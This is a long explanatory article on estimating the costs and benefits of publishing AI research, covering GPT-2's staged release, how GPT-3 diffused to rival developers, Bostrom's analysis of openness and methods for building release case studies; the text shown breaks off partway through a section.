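# Cost-benefit analysis of publishing AI research: estimating how releases affect progress and competition

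## What developers can publish and why the choice is disputed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) produce results that other people can use, such as trained models, cheaper training methods, and measurements of what a system can do. A developer can publish all of a result, publish part of it, wait, share it with a few outsiders, or keep it private. A *release* is any act that makes a model or finding available outside the developer, whether through a product or a blog post. Cost-benefit analysis of releases tries to estimate who gains from a release, how much it speeds up other developers, and whether it changes how rivals behave.

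For a long time, few people in the field treated what to publish as a decision. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. It describes a default in which researchers publish a paper at a conference, reviewers judge it on scientific merit, and colleagues expect the researchers to put the code, the trained model and any new dataset online too. This lets others check a result and build on it, but it does not take risks to society into account. Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reorganize publication around risk. Even under this default, Google and Facebook kept some datasets that only their own researchers could use.

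### What goes into a model

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. The largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose release in 2019 started the modern dispute, had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and the code for its network's structure can run the model, copy it, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on material of their choosing.

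*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic that the training takes, counted in floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). For models of this type a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had 175 billion weights and saw about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Compute costs money, so it limits who can repeat a result. Shevlane puts the cloud bill for reproducing GPT-2 at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, a sum that many research groups could find.

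*Hyperparameters* are the settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers in the network or the size of each adjustment to the weights. Finding good values often takes expensive trial runs, so a published list saves others that expense. In 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to copy GPT-2 without such a list. He spent about 200 hours on it, starting from code that OpenAI had released and that he reckoned was "basically 80%" of what he needed. His model performed much worse than the original. Rowan Zellers led the team behind Grover, a similar model that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably the wrong optimisation settings.

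*Scaling laws* are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how a model's errors fall as the number of weights and the amount of data and compute grow. A developer can use one to forecast a large model's performance from experiments on small models before paying to train it, and to decide how to split a budget between a bigger network and more text. A scaling law takes up a few lines in a paper and is useful without any model's weights.

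### The forms a release can take

Developers usually combine several forms of publication. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, contained sample texts and test scores and linked to a technical paper and a small version of the model. OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models. The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing. Most of its examples come from Shevlane's account, but the dataset example comes from an update OpenAI added to the GPT-2 post.

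| Form | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The news that something exists or works | Leahy's blog post of June 2019 about a GPT-2 copy, which he then decided not to share |
| Capability results | Scores and samples, without the method | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, 2023 |
| Paper with method | A description of how to build the system | The GPT-3 paper, May 2020 |
| Code | Programs for training or running a model | The training code for Grover, May 2019 |
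| Data | Text, images or other material to train or test on | About 250,000 samples of GPT-2 output per model and setting, May 2019 |
| Structured access | Use through an interface that the developer controls, without the weights | GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface, 2020 |
| Open weights | The trained model, to download, run and modify | Salesforce's CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, September 2019 |

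The order is only rough. Structured access can reveal less about method to a competitor than a good paper does, though it gives ordinary users far more capability. Even a bare announcement provides an *existence proof*: it shows that something can be done, which alone may persuade others to try.

Whether a release can be reversed also matters. A developer that offers structured access can withdraw the model, restrict what it does or replace it with a safer one, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened.

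### From GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them for misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It released the version with 124 million parameters that month, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The factors OpenAI listed at the May release amounted to an informal cost-benefit analysis without numbers, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate the model, how OpenAI had seen it used in the wild and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses.

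The nine months also gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to gather evidence. Four research institutions studied the model under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. In November OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell survey gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the largest version added little to the model's power to deceive. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company's monitoring found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that misuse had occurred.

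That last finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI was monitoring public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and skilled criminals are hard to observe. They also attribute the discussion of misuse they did find to press coverage of the initial announcement, so some of the interest in misuse came from OpenAI's warning.

Meanwhile, other people built similar models. In May, the Grover team withheld its largest version but sent it to researchers who emailed, after searching the web for the sender's name. Two graduate students at Brown University posted a full-size replica of GPT-2 in August, and Salesforce released CTRL in September. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something comparable to the largest model. He bases that range on the dates of the rival releases.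 It covers only the length of the delay, and there is little evidence about how much harm the delay prevented.

OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they also wanted to set a precedent before models became dangerous enough for publication habits to matter. The same argument persuaded Leahy not to put his copy online as he had planned. A call with OpenAI about disinformation had not changed his mind, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that although GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, a norm of caution was worth protecting. An assessment that counts only the misuse of GPT-2 leaves out the possible benefit of protecting that norm.

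In 2020, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but not the model's weights. Customers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI vetted applications, barred targeted political messaging and monitored use. Through monitoring, it learned that users of a storytelling application were generating sexual stories involving children, which it could hardly have discovered if they had been running a downloaded copy of the model. The API was also OpenAI's first product, and Shevlane points out that shutting down a paying customer's application might go against the company's business interests.

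Secrecy increased in 2023 with GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report gave test results but omitted the model's size, its training compute and how the company assembled its training data, citing both competition and safety. In 2026, some developers release open weights, others sell access and publish little about their methods, and a few have limited their most capable systems to selected customers.

### Arguments for and against release

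The oldest argument for openness is that it lets outsiders verify a developer's claims about its own model. These claims are hard to check from outside, and Shevlane notes that the best description of a model is the model itself. A related argument is that safety researchers need access to models. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders who cannot study a model will have no way to counter one that an adversary builds. Early access for selected researchers meets some of this need, but auditors who depend on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access.

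Published models are also useful. Within months of GPT-2's first release, programmers and writers were using it for code completion and grammar correction. Openly available multilingual models can help with languages that have too little text to train a model of their own. Some people also want AI widely shared to spread power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reports that even the AI safety community disagreed about openness, partly because many feared that a few people would end up controlling the most advanced systems and their values.

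The main arguments against release are that it can speed up AI progress overall, help rivals catch up and so push everybody to hurry, and give a tool to people who will misuse it. All three depend on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the release. Many of Shevlane's interviewees thought withholding was futile because others would soon produce the same work. An assistant professor at New York University told the press in 2019 that one person with enough compute could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. That forecast was too confident, since a full-size copy took about six months to appear online, but both students and companies did produce copies.

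One developer's decision to withhold research has limited effect because so many other organisations publish. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020. Conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS, the most prestigious of them, introduced ethical review that year. It flagged 13 papers and rejected four of them, for a programme of nearly 2,000 papers. In practice, it is usually the company employing the researchers that can withhold their work.

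It is also hard to say which results deserve such treatment. AI research advances in small steps, and critics of OpenAI pointed out that GPT-2 beat the previous record on one standard test of word prediction by only 0.8 points. A laboratory that calls its own work dangerous also implies that the work is a breakthrough, and university researchers tended to see this as marketing. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays on both sides that year, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The second defended OpenAI on the ground that researchers have to consider the impact and misuse of what they release.

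### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The first systematic statement of the problem predates GPT-2. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, circulated it as a technical report in 2016 and published it in 2017 as *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and he considered its short-term and long-term effects separately.

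In the short run, openness spreads existing techniques to more users at almost no cost. Bostrom thought this effect was good but small, because so much was already public. Over a period long enough for new research to mature, openness also affects developers' incentives. Requiring every developer to be open would reduce duplicated work, but it could also discourage investment, since firms profit less from ideas they cannot keep to themselves. Bostrom did not say whether the net effect would be to speed up or slow down progress. He thought a single developer that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress, because other developers would still have incentives to invest. The gain would be greatest if it published theory and methods rather than a competing product. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm over both periods.

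The balance shifts in his long-run analysis, which concerns AI that matches or exceeds human ability in general. He asked how openness affects two problems: getting such systems to do what their designers intend, and getting the people who control them to serve the common good. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them are close to the lead. In his example, the safety work takes another six months once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can wait that long and stay ahead, but in a close race the one that waits may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

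Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. A tighter race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the technology. Outside researchers may also help safety more than performance, because people fool themselves more easily about whether their system is safe than about whether it works. He still concluded that openness about science and code could raise the risk of catastrophe if it persisted into the final stages of development. He favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, but had mixed views on openness about capabilities, because advance notice helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Early openness about science worried him less, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. However, a developer's promise to share isn't credible if it reserves the right to stop sharing later.

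Some of the disagreement that remains is about values. Nearly 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares mostly about those alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI sooner. Someone who counts all future generations equally will care far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about how soon the benefits arrive.

Bostrom's argument is empirically weak because he offered no estimates. He gave little weight to the speed of AI progress because he expected marginal changes in openness to have at most a modest effect on it. That was a reasonable guess when leading companies regularly published their latest work. When developers keep most of their methods private, a single disclosure could help other developers advance more than he assumed. Researchers can try to measure this effect from past cases.

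Anyone weighing a release first has to identify the information it contains, since a test score, a training method and a file of weights help different people. They then estimate how much time the release saves other developers, and after that how rivals will change their speed, spending and care in response. Next, they weigh the benefits to users and researchers against the added misuse. Finally, they consider the form of release, because a delay, a partial paper or structured access may keep much of the benefit with less harm.

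## Which information speeds up other developers most

A release usually contains several pieces of information, and each piece helps different people. The GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI published in May 2020, showed that a very large language model could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. It also gave the network's design, its hyperparameters and a description of its training text, but not the training code or the weights. To estimate how much such a release will help other developers, an analyst has to assess each piece separately.

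### Taking a release apart

Information saves a group time only if it supplies something the group lacks. An analyst can start by listing everything that outsiders would know or have after the release that they don't have now, including facts that nobody set out to publish, such as how fast the model runs or that the project succeeded. The analyst can then name the groups likely to use each item and work out what currently stops each group from building the same thing. The obstacles differ between a rival with plenty of computing power, a company with money but few experienced engineers, and a university group.

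A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose a developer must first become convinced that a project is worth the money, and only then starts writing code, collecting data and obtaining computing power, all in parallel. The time until it has its own version is

$$T = t_{\text{decide}} + \max(t_{\text{code}},\ t_{\text{data}},\ t_{\text{compute}})$$

In an invented example, a team takes six months to decide to pursue a project, then two months to write the code, one to get the data and three to get the computing power. The last three tasks overlap, so the total is nine months. Publishing the code saves nothing, because the team would have written it while waiting for the computers. News that the project works could save most of the six months. In real projects, some tasks can't overlap, and a good paper shortens several of them at once. But when tasks do overlap, adding up the time that each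 published item saves can give the wrong total.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper classifies these hazards partly by the form in which the information is spread, and four of these forms apply well to AI releases.

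A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed content. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the closest equivalent is a file of model weights, which is complete in itself but can't be usefully summarized.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing that such a thing is possible can help others succeed. The idea behind GPT-3 was to trust the scaling laws and train a far larger model, which is easy to state but costs millions of dollars to act on.

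An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws attention to information that is already public. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May, but the big surge of interest came later, when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The common defence that information is "already public" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and OpenAI's public warning about GPT-2 prompted some of the discussion of misuse that the company later found.

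A *template hazard* comes from an example that others imitate. Bostrom notes that a competitor can copy a firm's processes or organisation as well as its products. OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 through an API became such a template. The Israeli company AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur later offered their own large models in the same way. This imitation may have done some good, because a developer that keeps the weights can also watch for misuse.

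Bostrom's categories help make the list of items complete, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is. Deciding which item saves a rival the most time requires evidence from actual releases.

### What helped developers catch up with GPT-3

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities. Most of his figures are best guesses, informed by public records and conversations with people who had built such models. He gives each figure a 90% interval, a range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

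Cottier concluded that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories under one parent company, had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model. They lacked only an understanding of how useful it would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Once they understood this, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. He doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.

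There is some supporting testimony, but not much. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale first, though it was unclear whether the company would have made this a priority. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both laboratories' work by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this speedup came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge.

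Training code mattered more to groups with fewer engineers. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, set out to copy GPT-3 and released a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Cottier estimates that published code for GPT-3 would have saved the group two months (one to six months). Meta released its copy, OPT-175B, that May, and he estimates that the code would have saved it only two weeks (one to six weeks). EleutherAI had worked on its code for more than a year, whereas the logbook of Meta's project covers about 11 weeks, so Meta had much less time to save.

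EleutherAI also had to assemble its own training text. Cottier estimates that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code for cleaning one, delayed the group by four weeks, with a range of one to ten. He had little evidence beyond EleutherAI's report that removing duplicates from its dataset, the Pile, took several days, from which he inferred that the whole job took at least ten times as long. EleutherAI then published the Pile, and Meta trained OPT-175B partly on it. Cottier calls this kind of process a *diffusion cascade*, in which a developer keeps a model private but the datasets, tools and smaller models that other people publish make it steadily easier to reproduce.

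Tools spread in the same way. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most developers train on, published a program called Megatron-LM for training large models across many machines. Meta, EleutherAI and AI21 Labs all used it, so even Meta, a large company with good engineers, found it useful.

Published weights did little to help leading developers, mainly because they arrived so late. By the time Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers, two years after GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had better models. Cottier expected open copies to speed up progress on practical tasks by about half a month (range zero to two months), because more people could experiment with prompts and fine-tuning. He did not expect them to speed up the training of new and stronger models. He thinks that even if somebody had published weights much sooner, anyone training a new model would still have been short of compute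 and skilled people.

Compute was the largest obstacle for most other groups, and no publication could remove it. Cottier estimates that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. EleutherAI knew what GPT-3 could do, had its published hyperparameters and wrote its own code, but could not get enough chips to train a model of that size. Its GPT-NeoX-20B model has 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

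Cottier also ranked the items by how careful developers should be about publishing them. Algorithmic insights call for the most care, followed by training data, trained models, software tools and training code. This order does not quite match his time estimates, since missing code delayed EleutherAI about twice as long as missing data. The ranking reflects his wider judgement about risk, while the estimates concern one or two projects. His cases clearly support only the top place, for insights, so the order of the rest should carry little weight.

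### Why knowing that something works can be worth more than the code

An existence proof helps most at the point where a developer decides whether to try at all. A developer will fund an uncertain project if

$$pV > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of succeeding and $C$ the cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that success would be worth 50 million dollars and an attempt costs 10 million. At a 10% chance of success the expected value is 5 million, and a sensible manager refuses. If a rival then shows that the thing can be done, and the manager's estimate rises to 60%, the expected value is 30 million and the project goes ahead. The manager still has no code, no data and no description of the method.

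Published code mainly lowers the cost $C$, and it doesn't lower it by much for a large training run, because most of the money goes on computing. A laboratory with good engineers can write the code itself, but it can't easily find out whether an expensive idea works without paying for the experiment. When one developer announces that an idea worked, the others learn this without paying for the experiment themselves.

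The knowledge also changes how people work after the decision. Researchers can drop the competing approaches they would otherwise have tried. If their first attempt fails, they can assume the fault is in their own version and keep looking for it, whereas a team without the proof might reasonably conclude that the idea was bad. Researchers asking for a bigger budget can also point to the rival's result.

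Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls it a "four minute mile" effect when one laboratory's breakthrough leads others to put great effort into repeating it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. DeepMind demonstrated the system in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that are not yet public, and published the full method about seven months later, on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

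The RoseTTAFold team had worked from an outline of AlphaFold 2. They knew that it went directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins to a structure, and that one component handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They also knew that it used *attention*, a mechanism by which a network weighs how much each part of its input matters to every other part. They did not know the exact architecture, the quantity that training minimised or the training tricks. On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold needed about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

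This is good evidence that a capable team can achieve most of a result without the paper or the code. It's weaker evidence that knowing the result is possible would be enough, because the outline of the architecture also gave the team a real clue. Nobody knows how long they would have taken if DeepMind had disclosed nothing. The remaining gap of ten points is a rough indication of how much the withheld details mattered at the time, though part of it may reflect the smaller training run.

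The same reasoning explains why a product launch or a benchmark score helps competitors even when the developer keeps its method secret. A high score on a hard test shows that some method produces that ability. A launch also shows that the system works well enough for customers to use, and it lets outsiders measure the system. Epoch AI, for instance, inferred from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably had several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months.

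How much an announcement reveals depends on how surprising and credible it is. If every leading laboratory already expects a result, the news changes few decisions. A claim without samples, scores or outside users may not persuade anyone to spend money. A developer that also wants to withhold the existence proof has to keep the whole project quiet for a while. DeepMind came close to this with Gopher, which it trained in late 2020 but did not describe publicly until December 2021. Cottier estimates that the paper could have appeared nine months earlier and thinks the delay probably slowed others significantly, but he did not quantify the effect.

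### How the answer depends on the recipient

Proof that something can be done helps most when a developer already has everything else it needs. EleutherAI took its goal from GPT-3 but could not get enough chips to reach it. So a disclosure may speed up frontier developers without being enough for a small group, or transform a small group's work without advancing the frontier.

Published methods often favour the largest developers. Some methods, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute as training runs grow, so a laboratory with ten times the compute gains more from the same paper. Leading developers do use each other's published methods. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, traced the techniques used in the ten largest documented language models and found that Google had originated the most widely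 adopted ones. The models had adopted OpenAI's innovations about a third as often. These counts don't measure how much sooner each model appeared because of the borrowed methods.

A smaller laboratory that reads the same paper still has to run experiments and train a new model. Epoch AI points out that if the final training run takes, say, three months, the laboratory that invented the method moves further ahead in that time. It also found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if copying gave them everything they needed.

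Weights help people who could not afford to train a model themselves. Cottier estimates that the compute for OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million. He estimates that someone with the weights of BLOOM, an open model of similar size, could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240. They would need some skill but no large team. For an academic studying how models behave, or a criminal producing spam, weights may be the only item on the list that matters.

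The first five rows of the table give Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. These estimates describe particular projects and use different units, so they can't be added together.

| Information | Who gains most | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the approach works | Leading developers that already have compute, data and engineers | Google and DeepMind: 6 months sooner (1 to 18) |
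| Method and hyperparameters | Anyone repeating the work, and the richest developers if the gain grows with compute | Hyperparameters alone: 8% off the compute cost of a copy (1% to 20%) |
| Training code | Groups short of engineers | EleutherAI: 2 months sooner (1 to 6). Meta: 2 weeks sooner (1 to 6) |
| Training data | Small groups that would have to build a dataset | EleutherAI: 4 weeks sooner (1 to 10) |
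| Weights, two years late | Researchers and users who cannot afford to train a model | Practical tasks: half a month sooner (0 to 2). New leading models: no significant effect |
| Model outputs | Developers with much less compute than the leaders | Epoch AI: possibly several times less compute for similar performance |

### Whether the ranking still holds

Cottier acknowledges serious limitations. He generalised from a few cases in one area of AI, many of his numbers could be several times too high or too low, and he did most of the research between April and August 2022.

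Cottier's results are also hard to apply to the present because the developers of all nine models he studied published their architecture and hyperparameters. His estimates for code therefore measure what code adds when a detailed paper is already available. Since GPT-4, leading developers have often left such details out. Code or a thorough technical report may now be the only public source for a method, in which case publishing it also reveals the insight behind the method. Cottier allowed for this. He was 90% confident that code published long after a result would speed up the top developers by no more than a month, but he thought that code containing efficiency improvements new to them would matter a good deal.

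His finding about weights depended on a two-year delay, so it is little evidence about what happens when a developer publishes the weights of a model close to the frontier. Epoch AI notes that even developers with the most compute can copy from smaller ones, and that open models make this easier.

Model outputs are the largest addition to the list of information that speeds up other developers. Developers now train models on text generated by stronger models, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this may do more than copied methods to help laboratories with less compute keep up. Selling access to a model therefore gives competitors training data as well as proof that the model works.

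None of this is a reason to move the existence proof from the top of the list for well-resourced rivals, and the response to o1 is consistent with that ranking. The order of the items below it is much less certain than it looked in 2022.

### Safety research that may also raise capability

The same method applies to research that aims to make AI safer. The hardest case is *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to detect models that deceive their users, but people who understand a machine better can usually improve it too.

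Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe several ways interpretability research could speed up capabilities work. A finding might improve models directly or inspire someone else's improvement, and a tool for inspecting models might help engineers test changes faster. At the time, they knew of very few capability gains from the field. They warned that a few findings will probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without trouble has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

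*Interpretability externalities case study* describes how interpretability research published by Anthropic, which also sells leading models, inspired H3, a network design from December 2022. The research was about *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it in the same way. H3 replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention but slightly more than doubles it for H3's mechanism. A later design called Hyena built on H3, and its paper cited the same Anthropic research.

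Both papers credit the interpretability work, but that doesn't show that the design would have come later without it. One reply to the case study added that, as far as its writer knew, no advance of this kind had reached the best models, because most clever changes to network design stop helping as models grow. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, instead credits many fundamental improvements to sustained study of attention, including the odd ways models concentrate it on certain words. Much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to build better models, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability.

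Safety researchers draw opposite conclusions from this record. Some think publication is clearly good, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capability, so a shared finding helps interpretability more. Others expect publication to become more dangerous as interpretability research succeeds. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post described AI research as "all one tech tree", in which any insight deep enough to make a network safe would also help someone build a stronger one. On this view, publication has been harmless so far only because the field has not yet learned very much.

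I find the commenter's point hard to dismiss, but secrecy has costs as well.

Inspection tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. One commenter in the discussion said they would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier within five years if everybody could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. The six-month figure is hypothetical, but it gives others a specific number to dispute.

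Several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected cared more about which projects to pursue than about whether to publish the results. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued that most work harmful enough to hide is probably not worth doing, and that fear of indirect effects would paralyse a young field. Stephen Casper likewise suggested avoiding work that is too risky to publish, and noted that many methods for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. Nate Soares preferred a large community that shares its findings only among its members and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

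Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They would publish low-risk work widely and first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small number of trusted people. A study that finds one more example of a known mechanism carries very little risk, as do most methods for detecting what a network represents. A basic insight into how networks learn is riskier because it could change how everyone designs and trains them. Sharing with a trusted circle is difficult in practice because such circles barely exist outside individual organisations. When a commenter asked how sharing within a "local cluster" would work, the proposer replied that they mostly meant keeping the research within a single group.

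## How to build a case study of a past release

A case study of a release compares what happened after it with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Records can establish much of what happened, but the estimate is a judgement. Most of the effort goes into explaining the reasoning behind the estimate clearly enough for other people to find any weak steps.

Cottier's study of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities is the most complete example to follow. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 people, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models and the rest were AI governance researchers. His public database has a row for each model, with notes explaining individual figures, so a reader who doubts one number can change it and keep the others.

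The analyst first defines the release and the outcome, dates the events, lists who received what, and traces what they did with it. The analyst then estimates the *rediscovery delay*, the time until another developer would have found or published the same thing anyway, and puts an interval around it. This estimate is converted into a *date shift*, which is how much earlier a given capability arrives because of the release. Finally, the analyst looks for evidence against the answer.

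### Defining the release and the outcome

"The release of GPT-3" could refer to the scaling laws published in January 2020, the GPT-3 paper published in May, the API, or the demonstrations that users posted in July. An analyst has to choose one or say that the estimate covers several. Cottier's estimate for Google and DeepMind covers several, since it measures the effect of knowing about GPT-3, however they learned of it.

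A case study needs to define its outcome with a rule that another person could apply and get the same list. Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every token), was trained to predict the next token, and took at least $10^{23}$ operations to train on enough text to roughly follow the scaling laws. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, because a badly run project can waste any amount of it. But developers report benchmark scores so inconsistently that scores alone would not have given him a usable rule.

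He then filtered an existing database of machine-learning systems for language models above the threshold and checked by hand which ones were dense. He also asked people in the field, including Leahy, who had by then co-founded EleutherAI, about attempts he might have missed. Seven of the nine models he studied closely met the definition, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B. The other two, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and a Chinese model called PanGu-alpha, fell short of GPT-3. He kept them because they looked like failed attempts to match it, which can show what stopped people.

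Cottier's result depended heavily on how he defined a successful copy. His Rethink Priorities study counts a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B was about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it just qualified, and the study reports that a successful copy took 23 months. Readers then told Cottier that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. In January 2023 he added a correction saying that, if he were starting again, he probably would not call it a successful replication. Under that stricter standard, 23 months is only a lower bound for a faithful copy. Asking a few users whether the two models were equivalent, before calculating anything, would have caught this.

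### Dating the events and tracing use

The next step is a timeline. The one below comes from Cottier's research, and the first date is his best guess.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | GPT-3 finishes training |
| 23 January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws |
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 19–25 July 2020 | Google searches for GPT-3 peak, after users post demonstrations |
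| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher, and EleutherAI starts its code repository |
| May 2021 | Naver, a South Korean company, announces HyperCLOVA, the first comparable model that another developer made public |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B |
| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B |

Publication dates alone would be misleading here. DeepMind published its paper on a better model 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, but it had finished training that model after seven. Cottier thinks the GPT-3 paper itself could have been ready four months before it appeared, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed it on purpose.

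Information can also leak before a release. In February 2020, 11 months before OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E, a magazine article described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on text and images, apparently DALL-E or a forerunner. At least two people at leading developers told Cottier informally that peers at different companies sometimes share news. A case study should therefore measure time from the earliest date when a recipient could plausibly have known about the work.

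Exact dates help separate causes. Searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July. If a rival approved a large model in June, the July demonstrations could not have caused that decision.

The analyst then notes which items each recipient had, when its access began and on what terms. Two "released" models can reach very different numbers of people. Anyone could download BLOOM, but Meta wanted applicants for OPT-175B to have published relevant research. Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people were eligible for OPT-175B, with a range of 200 to 3,000.

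Proof that a recipient used an item is better than proof that it could have. The best evidence is usually a written statement by the recipient. EleutherAI wrote in its paper that it based its hyperparameters on GPT-3's because searching for its own at that size was impractical. Code is nearly as good, since anyone can see that a project imports Megatron-LM. A project's code history and logbook also show how long the work took, which limits how much time a release could have saved. Meta's logbook covers 11 weeks, so published code can't have saved it six months. Calendar time can overstate the work when contributors are part time, as most of EleutherAI's were. A bare citation is weak evidence, because researchers also cite papers out of courtesy.

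Interviews fill the gaps and work best when the questions are precise. Irving said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind a push, but not whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge. A follow-up question about what changed, and in which month, might have settled it.

### Estimating the rediscovery delay

Cottier made three estimates of when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, given only what they knew just before it appeared.

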